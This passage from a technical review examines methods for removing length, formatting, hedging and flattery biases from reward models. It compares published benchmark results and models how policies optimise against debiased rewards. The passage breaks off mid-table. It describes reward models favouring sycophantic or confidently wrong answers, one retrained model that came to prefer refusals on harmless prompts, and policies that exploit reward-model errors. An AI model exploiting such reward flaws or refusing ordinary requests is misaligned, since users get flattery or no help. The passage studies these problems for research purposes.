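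On RM-Bench, GRM's accuracies after calibration were nearly equal at 69.5%, 70.2% and 67.0%, close to the pattern of an invariant model. Its overall score rose by 0.9 points, though its Normal accuracy fell by 1.3 points. On RewardBench, calibration would look much more successful for FsfairX, which it overcorrected, than for GRM, which it left better balanced.

Subtracting 0.001 per character, a much simpler correction, did better in some respects. It raised FsfairX's overall score by 3.0 points on RewardBench and 1.7 on RM-Bench, and its Normal accuracy rose too. But the effect of a fixed penalty depends on the scale of a model's scores. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* reports that the same penalty had no effect on some reward models, so 0.001 isn't a safe default.

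### Fixing the neurons that track a cue

Shinoda and colleagues argue that their method, CIRM, avoids this trade-off. It covers five cues: length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks and bold type. For each cue, they measure the correlation between each neuron's activation and the amount of the cue across 500 RewardBench items. They select the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations and replace their activations with their median values whenever the reward model scores an answer, so that these neurons no longer respond to differences between answers.

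The researchers report improvements on pairs where length favours the right answer and on pairs where it favours the wrong one, but the improvements are tiny. GRM got two more pairs of the first kind right, one more of the second, and one more where the answers were of equal length. FsfairX got one more of each right. Both models became slightly less accurate on pairs where paragraph breaks favoured the wrong answer.

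The models' preference for style changed little on RM-Bench. The gap between Easy and Hard narrowed from 41.0 to 38.6 points for GRM and widened from 38.6 to 39.9 for FsfairX. The method avoided a trade-off mainly because it barely changed the models. It altered 1.7% of neurons in GRM and fewer than 0.1% in FsfairX.

These results don't rule out editing neurons as a debiasing method. They also don't show what would happen if the intervention removed most of the style preference, which is when preference accuracy would be likely to drop.

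### A test on held-out human pairs

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* gives no scores on either benchmark, but it reports accuracy on about 5,000 held-out, annotator-labelled pairs from rm-static. The method, FiMi-RM, begins with an ordinary reward model. A small second network, with about 6,400 parameters, learns to predict the reward from length alone. The reward model then trains on the usual preference loss plus a penalty for correlation with that prediction. Training alternates between the two networks, so the prediction is updated as the reward model changes.

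This method can fit a curved relationship between length and reward, unlike a linear penalty. In the experiment, reward rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off.

| Reward model | All pairs | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
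| Gemma 2 9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

The gap between the two kinds of pair shrank from 24 points to 8 for Qwen and from 33 to 3 for Gemma. Overall accuracy hardly changed, even though the preferred answer was longer in 58% of the test pairs. This is better evidence against a large loss of preference accuracy than any of the RewardBench gains, because it comes from people's choices and debiasing changed the model substantially.

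The results still don't establish that debiasing causes no loss in benchmark accuracy. By the earlier paired calculation, the standard error is at least 0.4 points for Qwen and 0.5 for Gemma, so both overall changes could be due to chance. The Qwen result doesn't rule out a one-point loss. Each figure also appears to come from a single training run.

The one measurable change the researchers found in Qwen's fit to the preferences was a rise in preference loss from 0.530 to 0.566 during debiasing. They attribute this to the removal of the length shortcut, which is plausible, but the rise also means that the score differences matched the labels less well, which preference accuracy doesn't measure.

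### DIR and its penalty on information about the cue

The methods above either correct scores or penalise a correlation. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, try to remove any information about the cue from the comparison, including patterns that a correlation would miss. Their method is called DIR, and its aim is to maximise

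$$I(\text{preference};\, x, y, \bar y) \;-\; \lambda\, I(\text{preference};\, b).$$

Here $I$ is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another and is zero only when the two are independent. The two answers are $y$ and $\bar y$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of debiasing. The cue label $b$ records, for example, whether the chosen answer is longer.

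Neither quantity can be computed directly. For the first, Li and colleagues show that minimising the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss maximises a lower bound. For the second, they train a small classifier $q$ to guess the cue label from $h$, the difference between the reward model's internal states for the chosen and rejected answers. With $B$ pairs in a training batch, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\,\hat I, \qquad \hat I = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\log q(b_i \mid h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log q(b_j \mid h_i)\Big].$$

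(The paper prints the penalty with the opposite sign, which would increase the information and contradicts its stated aim.)

The first term in the brackets is high when the classifier gives each pair's true label a high probability. The second term is the same quantity computed with labels taken from other pairs in the batch. Suppose half the pairs are aligned. If the classifier always gives the true label a probability of 80%, the penalty is 0.69. If it can do no better than 50%, the penalty is zero. Each training step first updates the classifier to predict the labels better, then updates the reward model so that its internal states make the labels harder to predict.

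If the penalty reached zero, score differences would have the same distribution on aligned and conflicting training pairs, and accuracy would be the same on both. This condition is different from invariance. When longer answers win because they are much better, their score differences should be larger, but the penalty discourages that too. The penalty can also reach zero in a model that can no longer judge content. The preference loss counteracts this, which is why the value of $\lambda$ matters.

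### What DIR changed on each benchmark

Li and colleagues used reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. The clearest before-and-after comparison on RM-Bench comes from models trained on HelpSteer3, a human-labelled preference dataset. The researchers had added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to 40% of the responses, and 70% of those responses were the preferred ones.

Penalising information about length raised accuracy on Hard from 39.9% to 44.3% and lowered it on Easy and Normal by about 0.4 points each. Almost all of the overall gain of 1.2 points came from safety, where accuracy rose by 4.6 points. Chat and maths rose by less than half a point, and code fell by 0.6. When the inserted phrase appeared in 80% of the responses, the overall gain was 2.8 points, and more than half of that gain came from safety.

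Adding a second penalty for the inserted phrase gave a larger improvement in the 40% setting, with changes of −1.1 on Easy, +2.3 on Normal and +7.0 on Hard. Part of this gain may come from repairing damage the researchers caused by adding the phrase, since the ordinary model was trained on the same altered data. The style gap remained large in every version, at 41 points or more.

To test formatting bias, Li and colleagues followed the data recipe of Zhang and colleagues, adding a few pairs in which the bold or listed text was always preferred. The ordinary model chose the bold version 89.0% of the time and the listed version 92.5%. With DIR, the rates were 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the 50% expected from a model with no preference. Average accuracy over the four RewardBench subsets rose from 84.5% to 88.7%, but it fell from 98.3% to 93.0% on the subset where the ordinary model had scored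 highest.

DIR's gain on RewardBench is the largest among the methods here, but it doesn't show whether people would agree with the model more often. The researchers had also introduced the formatting preference that DIR removed. A model trained without any of the format-biased examples also had almost no formatting preference, but it averaged only 78.4% on RewardBench, so removing the preference can't by itself explain DIR's gain.

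In the paper, DIR's score on Chat Hard also rises from 78.9% to 83.6% when the classifier takes the difference between the two internal states as input, instead of both states side by side. Both scores come from DIR models, so the rise does not measure the effect of debiasing. Always choosing the shorter answer gives 90%, which is higher than either score.

Changes of about one point may be noise. The RM-Bench domain scores for DIR's default model differ by up to 1.1 points between two tables, which suggests variation between runs or in the evaluation. The paper reports no uncertainty intervals for these scores.

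The table lists the changes in percentage points. Some figures in the RewardBench column are averages over subsets and others are accuracy over all pairs, so small differences between studies mean little.

| Method and reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench Easy / Normal / Hard | RM-Bench overall | Held-out human pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, 33 models | +2.9 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
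| Calibration, FsfairX | +3.4 | −28.8 / −1.6 / +30.3 | About 0 | Not reported |
| Calibration, GRM | −0.2 | −17.2 / −1.3 / +21.3 | +0.9 | Not reported |
| Length penalty, FsfairX | +3.0 | −6.0 / +1.4 / +9.7 | +1.7 | Not reported |
| Length penalty, GRM | +0.2 | −2.7 / +0.1 / +5.6 | +1.0 | Not reported |
| CIRM, FsfairX | +0.1 | +0.5 / 0.0 / −0.8 | −0.1 | Not reported |
| CIRM, GRM | +0.2 | −0.5 / +0.4 / +1.9 | +0.6 | Not reported |
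| DIR for length, 40% setting | Not reported | −0.4 / −0.4 / +4.4 | +1.2 | Not reported |
| DIR for formatting | +4.3 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| FiMi-RM, Qwen2.5-7B | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | −0.4 |
| FiMi-RM, Gemma 2 9B | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | +0.9 |

No row has results in every column. The studies with large gains on RewardBench don't report preference accuracy on human votes, and the study with human votes doesn't report benchmark scores.

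### How the best strength depends on the test

Li and colleagues trained DIR at seven strengths, from $\lambda = 0.1$ to $\lambda = 10$, and plotted RewardBench accuracy alongside the correlation between reward and length. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the model behaved much like an ordinary reward model. At $\lambda = 10$, the correlation was lowest, but accuracy dropped sharply. Accuracy was highest at $\lambda = 1$, which they call the optimal balance and use in their main experiments.

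Even at $\lambda = 1$, much of the length preference remains. In the main length experiment, with models trained on the Skywork data, the correlation on RM-Bench fell only from 0.533 to 0.468.

On RM-Bench, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 increased the overall score from 69.4% to 70.2%. Accuracy fell from 88.9% to 74.9% on Easy and from 73.6% to 71.3% on Normal, but rose on Hard from a printed 47.9% (the overall score implies about 45.5%) to 64.4%. On data where 60% of the pairs are aligned, the same changes would lower accuracy by one to two points. Choosing $\lambda$ by RM-Bench score would therefore lead to the stronger setting, while using RewardBench or typical preference data would lead to the weaker one.

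Models with a weaker preference for length tend to score higher on RewardBench, so the score should have held steady or risen if $\lambda = 10$ had removed only that preference. The score fell, and Normal accuracy was also lower, which suggests that strong debiasing also removed information about quality.

A simple model shows why different tests favour different strengths even when nothing else is lost. Suppose the content scores favour the preferred answer by an amount that varies from pair to pair, normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1. The distribution is the same for aligned and conflicting pairs, and the model adds a bonus $t$ to the longer answer. If a share $p$ of the pairs is aligned, accuracy is

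$$A(t) = p\,\Phi(\mu + t) + (1-p)\,\Phi(\mu - t),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting the derivative to zero gives the bonus with the highest accuracy:

$$t^* = \frac{1}{2\mu}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The best bonus is positive when the longer answer usually wins, zero when wins are balanced, and negative when the shorter answer usually wins. It moves towards zero as $\mu$ grows.

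A model that gets 70% of pairs right on content alone has a $\mu$ of about 0.52. On a test with 42% aligned pairs, like the RewardBench split above, its best bonus is −0.31, which gives 70.8% accuracy. Using the bonus tuned on that test would give 67.0% on human data with 60% aligned pairs. Ignoring length would give 70.0% on the human data, and a bonus of +0.39 would give 71.3%, though that bonus also fits whatever bias the annotators had.

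### Choosing a strength without using the final test

Someone choosing a strength should therefore first decide how much the cue ought to count and how much preference accuracy they are willing to lose. They should then train or correct the model at several strengths, including zero, and plot reliance on the cue and accuracy together. Separate accuracy curves for aligned pairs, conflicting pairs, pairs matched for style, and a representative sample of human choices are more useful than one overall score. As on RM-Bench, a fall in accuracy on matched pairs suggests that the method is removing more than the cue. If accuracy becomes higher on conflicting pairs than on aligned ones, the model may have overcorrected, unless the aligned pairs are harder to judge.

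The best setting will often be the strongest one before matched accuracy falls, provided it doesn't exceed the chosen target and the human data rule out an unacceptable loss. Repeating the runs with several random seeds helps separate a real peak from a lucky run. The chosen model should then be evaluated on a test that wasn't used to choose it, with no further tuning afterwards.

The published studies only partly follow this. Li and colleagues plot bias and accuracy together, but they select $\lambda$ on RewardBench and don't describe using separate data to select it. Their RewardBench results at $\lambda = 1$ may therefore be somewhat optimistic. The RM-Bench results are less susceptible to this problem because a different $\lambda$ was best on that benchmark.

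Shinoda and colleagues kept the 500 pairs they used for selection out of the RewardBench test, and they did not use RM-Bench to choose settings. However, they tried 100 of the 16,807 possible combinations of settings for the five cues, and with 500 pairs, a single pair changes accuracy by 0.2 points. If two settings disagree on 5% of the pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about one point, so chance probably had a large effect on which setting won. This may be why they selected such a weak intervention for FsfairX.

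*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* used the same settings for all 33 models and kept $\gamma$ at 1 for its main results, although 1.4 scored better. These choices avoid tuning on the labels. The curve does use the scores and lengths of the test answers, which is legitimate when a developer has a large batch to correct. Correcting a single new answer would require a curve from other data.

FiMi-RM gives the preference loss and the correlation penalty equal weight, and *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* reports no results for other weights. Its two results on human pairs therefore don't show how preference accuracy changes with the strength of the penalty. A weaker penalty might have kept more agreement with annotators on pairs where the longer answer won, and testing one on the same held-out data could have shown how much.

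## Whether reliance moves from length to formatting, confidence or flattery

A plot of accuracy against reliance on length, like the one Li and colleagues used to choose $\lambda$, can't show whether the reward model now relies more on something else. Long answers often contain more lists and headings than short ones, and they may also differ in tone. A model that can no longer use length could rely on these cues instead. Lamparth and colleagues mostly study such substitution in the answers that optimization selects or produces, but it could also happen in the reward model itself. Researchers can check by scoring the same set of answers before and after debiasing and measuring how strongly the scores depend on each of several cues.

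### Subtracting length and retraining without it

Suppose a reward model's scores follow

$$r = a\,\ell + b\,f + c,$$

where $\ell$ is an answer's length, $f$ is its amount of formatting and $c$ is the part of the score that depends on content. Rescale both cues to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between them, and assume that $c$ is uncorrelated with either.

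One way to debias this model is to subtract $a\ell$ from each score without changing the model itself. Formatting then keeps its weight of $b$. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that if one fits a reward as a weighted sum of several cues, subtracting the fitted term for one cue doesn't change the fitted weights of the others. This result holds only for the answers used in the fit. The weights may differ on other answers because real rewards aren't exactly linear.

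Retraining the model with length barred has a different effect. Suppose the new model has to match the same target as closely as possible with a weight $w$ on formatting and none on length. If it keeps $c$, its average squared error is

$$a^2 + 2a(b-w)\rho + (b-w)^2,$$

which is smallest when

$$w = b + a\rho.$$

With $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.6$, the weight on formatting rises from 0.2 to 0.5. It rises because formatting now also stands in for length, not because the raters' taste in formatting has changed.

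The table compares these two corrections with a third, which predicts the reward from length alone and subtracts that prediction. The covariances measure how strongly the scores rise with each cue, without holding anything else fixed.

| Model | Weight on length | Weight on formatting | Covariance with length | Covariance with formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
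| Subtract the length term | 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Subtract a fit on length alone | −0.12 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Retrain with length barred | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

A fit on length alone has a slope of 0.62, because longer answers also have more formatting. Subtracting this fit removes the correlation with length but leaves a mild preference for the shorter of two equally formatted answers. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* uses this kind of fit, but with a curve instead of a line.

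The last column shows that a simple correlation can misrepresent how much a reward model relies on formatting. Subtracting the length term lowers the covariance with formatting from 0.50 to 0.20 without changing the weight on formatting, while retraining more than doubles that weight but leaves the covariance at 0.50. To detect substitution, an evaluator has to hold length fixed or edit the formatting alone.

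With more than two features, each remaining feature gains $a$ times its weight in the best linear prediction of length from those features. Some of the gain can therefore go to content, which is desirable. The same mechanism appeared in the earlier example of training on ties, where the weight on content rose slightly as the weight on the cue fell. The outcome depends on whether formatting or content better predicts length.

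Real methods fall between these cases. No method can stop a network that reads every token from using length, but training on ties makes length less useful for predicting the labels. A separate length network, like the one Shen and colleagues trained alongside the main model, should behave more like subtraction. It accounts for length during training, so the main model gains less from using formatting as a substitute.

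### What changes under a logistic loss

Reward models minimise the Bradley-Terry loss instead of squared error, and the relevant quantities are differences between two answers. When score differences are small, the loss is close to quadratic and $b + a\rho$ is a good approximation. When they are large, barring length has a second effect. The part of length that formatting can't predict now acts as noise in the raters' choices, and this noise shrinks every weight in the model. For normally distributed cue differences, a standard approximation gives

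$$w \approx \frac{b + a\rho}{\sqrt{1 + 0.35\,a^2(1-\rho^2)}}.$$

In the example above, this gives 0.49 instead of 0.50. If both original weights were six times larger, it would give about 1.7 instead of 3.0, which is still above the original 1.2.

When the cues are weakly correlated, the weight on formatting can fall. But the weight on content falls proportionally more whenever $a\rho$ is positive, so formatting still gains importance relative to content. An evaluator should therefore compare the weight on each cue with the weight on content, because a smaller weight on formatting may only mean that all the model's scores have moved closer together.

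### A precedent in image classification

Researchers had already seen this kind of shift in image classifiers. Li et al. (2023), a different group from the DIR team, called it the "Whac-A-Mole dilemma", after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. In their experiments, the images contained two shortcuts, but the mitigation method had labels for only one.

Lamparth and colleagues report that mitigating the labelled shortcut increased reliance on the unlabelled one. The accuracy gap for the unlabelled shortcut was larger than under ordinary training, while the gap for images with neither shortcut shrank, so testing only on images without shortcuts would have shown an improvement.

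*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of similar problems in language models, cites the finding as a reason to measure how shortcuts affect each other, and adds that this is harder when the shortcuts are unknown. Preference data pose a further difficulty because the length of an answer can be part of its quality, whereas an image's background does not change its correct class. So if a debiased reward model puts more weight on headings, some of that weight may reflect a real benefit to readers.

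### Newer reward models that penalise verbose correct answers

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models for several biases and tried to remove each bias with a linear correction. Three are Skywork-Reward-V2 models, built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The fourth, from AllenAI, also uses Llama 3.1 8B, and the fifth is the older DeBERTa model.

For length, they started with the verbose and concise correct solutions from the maths test described earlier. They averaged the model's final internal state over each group and took the difference between the averages as the direction for verbosity. Scaled to length one, this direction is the *probe*, $p$. Whenever the model scores an answer, the correction removes the part of the internal state $h$ that lies along the probe:

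$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p.$$

The strength $\alpha$ is normally 1. The method doesn't retrain the model. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each model scored the correct answer above the wrong one, before and after the correction.

| Reward model | Correct answer is concise | Correct answer is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
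| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

DeBERTa lost 37 points on verbose answers but little ability to judge maths, because its accuracy was already at chance when the answers were of similar length. Its 83.7% came from preferring the longer answer. The four newer models instead favoured shorter answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B was 25 points less accurate when the correct answer was verbose, and preferred a shorter wrong answer on almost 44% of the problems. The correction closed most of the gap for three of the newer models. Skywork-Llama-8B gained only 2.1 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

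Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to developers curating the training data against verbosity. That is plausible, but Fein and colleagues did not have versions of the same models trained without the curation. Some dislike of the verbose answers may also be reasonable, because a language model had padded them to at least two or three times their original length. Crowdworkers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study preferred the longer version in only a third of pairs. Still, padding doesn't justify choosing a wrong answer over a correct one, unless the rewriting introduced mistakes.

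A model that penalises padding on maths problems can still give higher scores to longer answers overall. Despite the reversal, the scores of the four newer models had positive rank correlations with length on RewardBench 2, between 0.27 and 0.47. The correction slightly raised all four correlations, with the largest increase, from 0.37 to 0.44, for AllenAI-Llama-8B, but lowered DeBERTa's from 0.61 to 0.07. These correlations mix answers to different prompts, and some of the longer answers may be better.

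### What the correction does to accuracy and other cues

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length correction, stayed at 70.1% with a similar correction for hedging, and was 69.3% with several corrections applied together. Fein and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't significantly degrade accuracy, but their test only rules out a loss of more than five points. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 1.9 points with the length correction. DeBERTa started at 26.4%, close to random guessing, so its small change is weak evidence of how the method affects accuracy.

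The correction may also change how the score responds to cues other than length. If the model computes its score as a weighted sum of the internal state, removing the probe subtracts a fixed multiple of $p^\top h$ from the score. This quantity isn't exactly length, because the verbose solutions also explain more steps and may use more formatting, and the probe can pick up these differences. The result that Lamparth and colleagues prove for subtracting a cue's own fitted term doesn't cover this case.

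Fein and colleagues measured each bias after removing the probe for that bias. They don't report how much the models penalised hedging, or how often the models agreed with a mistaken user, after correcting for length alone. The RewardBench 2 scores don't show whether the models shifted to these other cues, because a model can replace one cue with another and keep the same accuracy.

### Biases that resisted a linear correction

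To test for position bias, the researchers listed several answer options in the prompt and varied where the correct one appeared. DeBERTa favoured the last option, and the newer models tended to favour the first. On multiple-choice maths, the correction reduced the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the drop was only from 17.2 to 16.0.

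Agreement with the user was harder to correct. The user's message included a suggested answer, and the researchers measured how often a wrong suggestion changed the model's choice on questions it could otherwise answer. The rate ranged from 24% for Skywork-Qwen-8B to 63% for DeBERTa.

They then removed a direction that separates agreement from disagreement. On questions from BigBench, a collection of reasoning tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B then accepted fewer wrong suggestions (16.0% instead of 36.5%), but also fewer correct suggestions on questions it would otherwise have got wrong (16.8% instead of 57.0%). On maths, AllenAI-Llama-8B got worse on both measures. It accepted more wrong suggestions (88.7% instead of 75.6%) and fewer correct ones of this kind (27.6% instead of 96.3%).

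Part of the explanation is that the probe, as built, captures agreement whether the user is right or wrong, so removing it should affect both. But it may not be possible to build a better probe from these internal states. A linear classifier trained to tell the two kinds of agreement apart scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same kind of classifier scored between 0.84 and 1.00 for verbosity.

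The last bias is toward the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how likely each answer was under one language model compared with a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The average absolute correlation was only about 0.1, but individual correlations reached 0.37. All five reward models gave higher scores to text that was relatively likely under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This could reflect a preference for familiar phrasing, but Qwen may also assign higher probability to better answers. Fein and colleagues argue that a single linear correction can't remove this bias, because style is hard to separate from content and varies with the prompt.

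### Hedging and stated confidence

Length debiasing is likely to have side effects on hedging, because hedges add words and reward models tend to penalise them. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues attached different confidence ratings to the same responses and report that reward models used in policy training favour high stated confidence regardless of answer quality. Lamparth and colleagues trace the preference partly to human raters, citing evidence that annotators mark down expressions of uncertainty and miss more factual errors in assertive text.

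Fein and colleagues tested wording instead of ratings, comparing "The answer is ..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...". The models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points when only the correct answer was hedged. On multiple-choice maths, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the direct one in only 0.7% of cases. The one exception to the preference for confident wrong answers was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with plausible wrong options, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time.

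Removing a probe for hedging almost eliminated the average accuracy penalty in the newer models. It also made their preference for directness depend more on whether they could recognise the right answer. Before the correction, Skywork-Qwen-8B preferred the direct version of a correct answer 97% of the time on questions it judged correctly and 92% of the time on the others, averaged over four datasets. Afterwards, the figures were 68% and 48%.

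A related experiment shows that such a correction can easily remove useful information. The researchers added a low, medium or high confidence label to each correct answer, then checked whether each model preferred higher labels on questions it judged correctly. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 when they removed the confidence directions at full strength, but fell to 0.01 at one and a half times that strength. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, it rose from 0.27 to 0.33 at half strength but fell to 0.10 at full strength, the setting that had helped Skywork-Qwen-8B.

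Length debiasing could increase the net penalty for hedging even if it leaves the weight on hedging unchanged. Suppose a reward model subtracts 0.30 for a hedge but adds 0.02 for each word. A seven-word hedge then lowers the score by 0.16. Without the length bonus, it lowers the score by 0.30.

Retraining a reward model so that it can't use length could have the opposite effect. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that language models write longer answers when they are uncertain. If hedging has a weight of −0.30 and a correlation of 0.3 with length, the earlier formula with $a = 0.5$ changes its weight to −0.15. We therefore can't predict from theory alone whether a length-debiased model will penalise hedging more.

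A direct test would measure the hedging penalty in the same reward model before and after length debiasing, but such tests are hard to find. Comparing different models gives only weak evidence. DeBERTa, which had the strongest preference for verbose answers, lost 9.4 points of accuracy when the correct answer contained a hedge. The newer models, whose developers had worked against verbosity, lost between 22.6 and 30.6 points. This is consistent with the idea that removing a length bonus increases the penalty for hedging. But DeBERTa also has a different architecture, and its accuracy was close to chance on some of the tasks, so it had less to lose.

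### Flattery and agreement

The link between length and flattery is even less clear. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the prompt. If a reward model gives a bonus for length, removing that bonus would therefore slightly help the endorsing answers. However, a language model labelled which answers were endorsements. When the eight models gave a separate one-word verdict, siding with the poster had no reliable association with length.

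Other evidence suggests that length and flattery are more closely connected inside the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Beigi and colleagues, in which answers that exploited sycophancy and answers that exploited length occupied almost the same region of a reward model's internal states. A detector trained on one kind also worked on the other. Correcting for length might then also reduce the reward for flattery, instead of shifting reliance to it.

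Neither result measures flattery in a reward model after length debiasing. Li and colleagues tested DIR on flattering wrong answers, comparing it with an ordinary reward model and InfoRM, an earlier debiasing method. But that experiment targeted the flattery cue itself, so it can't show whether debiasing for length alone would make flattery more influential.

### Results that follow several cues

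Few published results measure reliance on other cues both before and after a correction for length. The clearest example comes from Shinoda and colleagues, who applied the length calibration from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* to FsfairX and then split RewardBench by several cues. Each row below compares accuracy on pairs where the cue favours the right answer with accuracy on pairs where it favours the wrong one. *Prompt overlap* is the share of an answer's words that also appear in the prompt.

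| Cue | Cue favours right answer | Cue favours wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 95.1 → 93.4 | 77.9 → 86.0 | 17.2 → 7.5 |
| Exclamation marks | 90.8 → 91.5 | 71.1 → 78.4 | 19.6 → 13.1 |
| Prompt overlap | 79.5 → 87.6 | 82.5 → 86.4 | −3.0 → +1.2 |

The gap for exclamation marks shrank, so there is no sign that the model began to use them instead of length. The gap for prompt overlap moved by 4.2 points towards answers that repeat the prompt. This may result from how overlap is defined, because a shorter answer with the same number of repeated words has a higher overlap. Both changes are also uncertain, because each is at most about two and a half standard errors by the paired calculation, and the exclamation mark figures are consistent with only 97 pairs where the cue favoured the wrong answer.

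The same table covers paragraph breaks and bold type, but those figures are less useful. The percentages for paragraph breaks imply different numbers of pairs before and after the length correction, and those for bold type suggest that the cue favoured the wrong answer in as few as three pairs. Shinoda and colleagues note, when discussing their own method, that corrections for different cues may interact, but they leave this for later work.

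Theory would also predict the result for FsfairX. Subtracting a function of length gives the model no chance to learn a substitute, and it should tend to shrink the gaps for cues that correlate with length. Retraining is more worrying because the model could learn a substitute, but there is less evidence about it. Reber and colleagues compared a debiased reward model with its original, and the results suggested a new penalty on complexity, but they tested only that one pair of models.

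A clearer side effect appeared in Wang and colleagues' three-target model, which began to prefer refusals on harmless prompts. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the reweighting may have removed legitimate information or that reliance may have shifted from length to refusal. The reversed labels among the refusal pairs suggest a more direct cause than refusal standing in for length. The new weights are only weakly related to formatting in the training data, but this doesn't show how the retrained model treats formatting.

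Debiasing several cues together may still shift the model's reliance to a cue left out. Lamparth and colleagues describe a method by Ye and colleagues (2025) that brought the correlations with three shortcuts close to zero, but nobody measured whether the model relied more on a fourth.

A better test would score the same pairs with both versions of a reward model and fit one equation to each set of score differences:

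$$\Delta r = w_\ell\,\Delta\ell + w_f\,\Delta f + w_h\,\Delta h + w_q\,\Delta q + \text{error}.$$

Here $\Delta\ell$, $\Delta f$ and $\Delta h$ are the differences in length, formatting and hedging, and $\Delta q$ is a difference in quality that people have rated separately. A rise in $w_f/w_q$, the weight on formatting relative to quality, after length debiasing would suggest that the model has replaced some of its reliance on length with reliance on formatting. Since quality ratings are imperfect and may share these biases, researchers should confirm the result by editing one cue at a time, starting with Markdown.

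## Testing the debiased model under optimization

Even a careful regression of this kind describes only the answers in the test set. A policy trained against the reward model writes new answers and shifts towards those the model scores highly, including kinds that are rare in the test set. Suppose one test answer in a thousand is a curt, confident guess, and the debiased model overrates such answers. This error can lower preference accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but the policy may learn to give curt, confident guesses almost every time.

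Optimization also depends only on how rewards differ between answers to the same prompt, so a bonus shared by all of a prompt's answers has no effect. But if that bonus varies between prompts, the variation is still included in a correlation between reward and length over a whole benchmark.

Policy training also depends on the size of score differences. Under the earlier $e^{\beta r}$ rule, halving every score has the same effect as halving the optimization strength $\beta$. The ranking of the answers doesn't change, but the policy stays closer to its starting point. Debiasing usually changes the spread of the scores, so it can weaken or strengthen optimization as well as change what the policy optimizes for.

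### Possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify debiasing methods by comparing two policies trained from the same starting policy at the same strength, one against the original reward model and the other against the debiased one. The classification depends on whether the second policy has higher or lower true quality than the first, and on whether the two differ in the average amount of any other spurious cue.

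| True quality | Other spurious cues unchanged | Another spurious cue changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with substitution |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A change in a feature that affects quality doesn't count as substitution. "Overcorrection" is broader here than in earlier sections and covers any loss of quality, whatever the cause, in which the other spurious cues don't change.

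### One reward model and four starting policies

No score computed on fixed answers can reliably tell these outcomes apart. Lamparth and colleagues prove it with a small example, in which every answer has three features: length $\ell$, confidence $f$ and quality $q$, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. (The proof leaves the two cues unnamed, but length and confidence are the pair that the researchers later study.) Only quality matters to people, but the reward model scores

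$$r = \ell + f + q.$$

The three features are uncorrelated in the test answers. A regression gives each a weight of 1, and debiasing subtracts the length term, leaving $r' = f + q$.

Suppose that four developers use these two reward models with different starting policies. All four policies write answers with the same average length, confidence and quality, but the correlations between these features differ. For normally distributed features, optimization shifts the average of each feature by $\beta$ times its covariance with the reward. If confidence and quality are uncorrelated, the covariance of quality with $r$ is $1 + \rho_{\ell q}$, where $\rho_{\ell q}$ is the correlation between length and quality, and its covariance with $r'$ is 1. Debiasing therefore changes the policy's average quality by $-\beta\rho_{\ell q}$ and, by the same argument, its average confidence by $-\beta\rho_{\ell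 f}$.

The table gives the results for $\beta = 1$ and a correlation of 0.1 between length and quality for the third policy. The proof allows any small positive correlation.

| Starting policy | Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with substitution |
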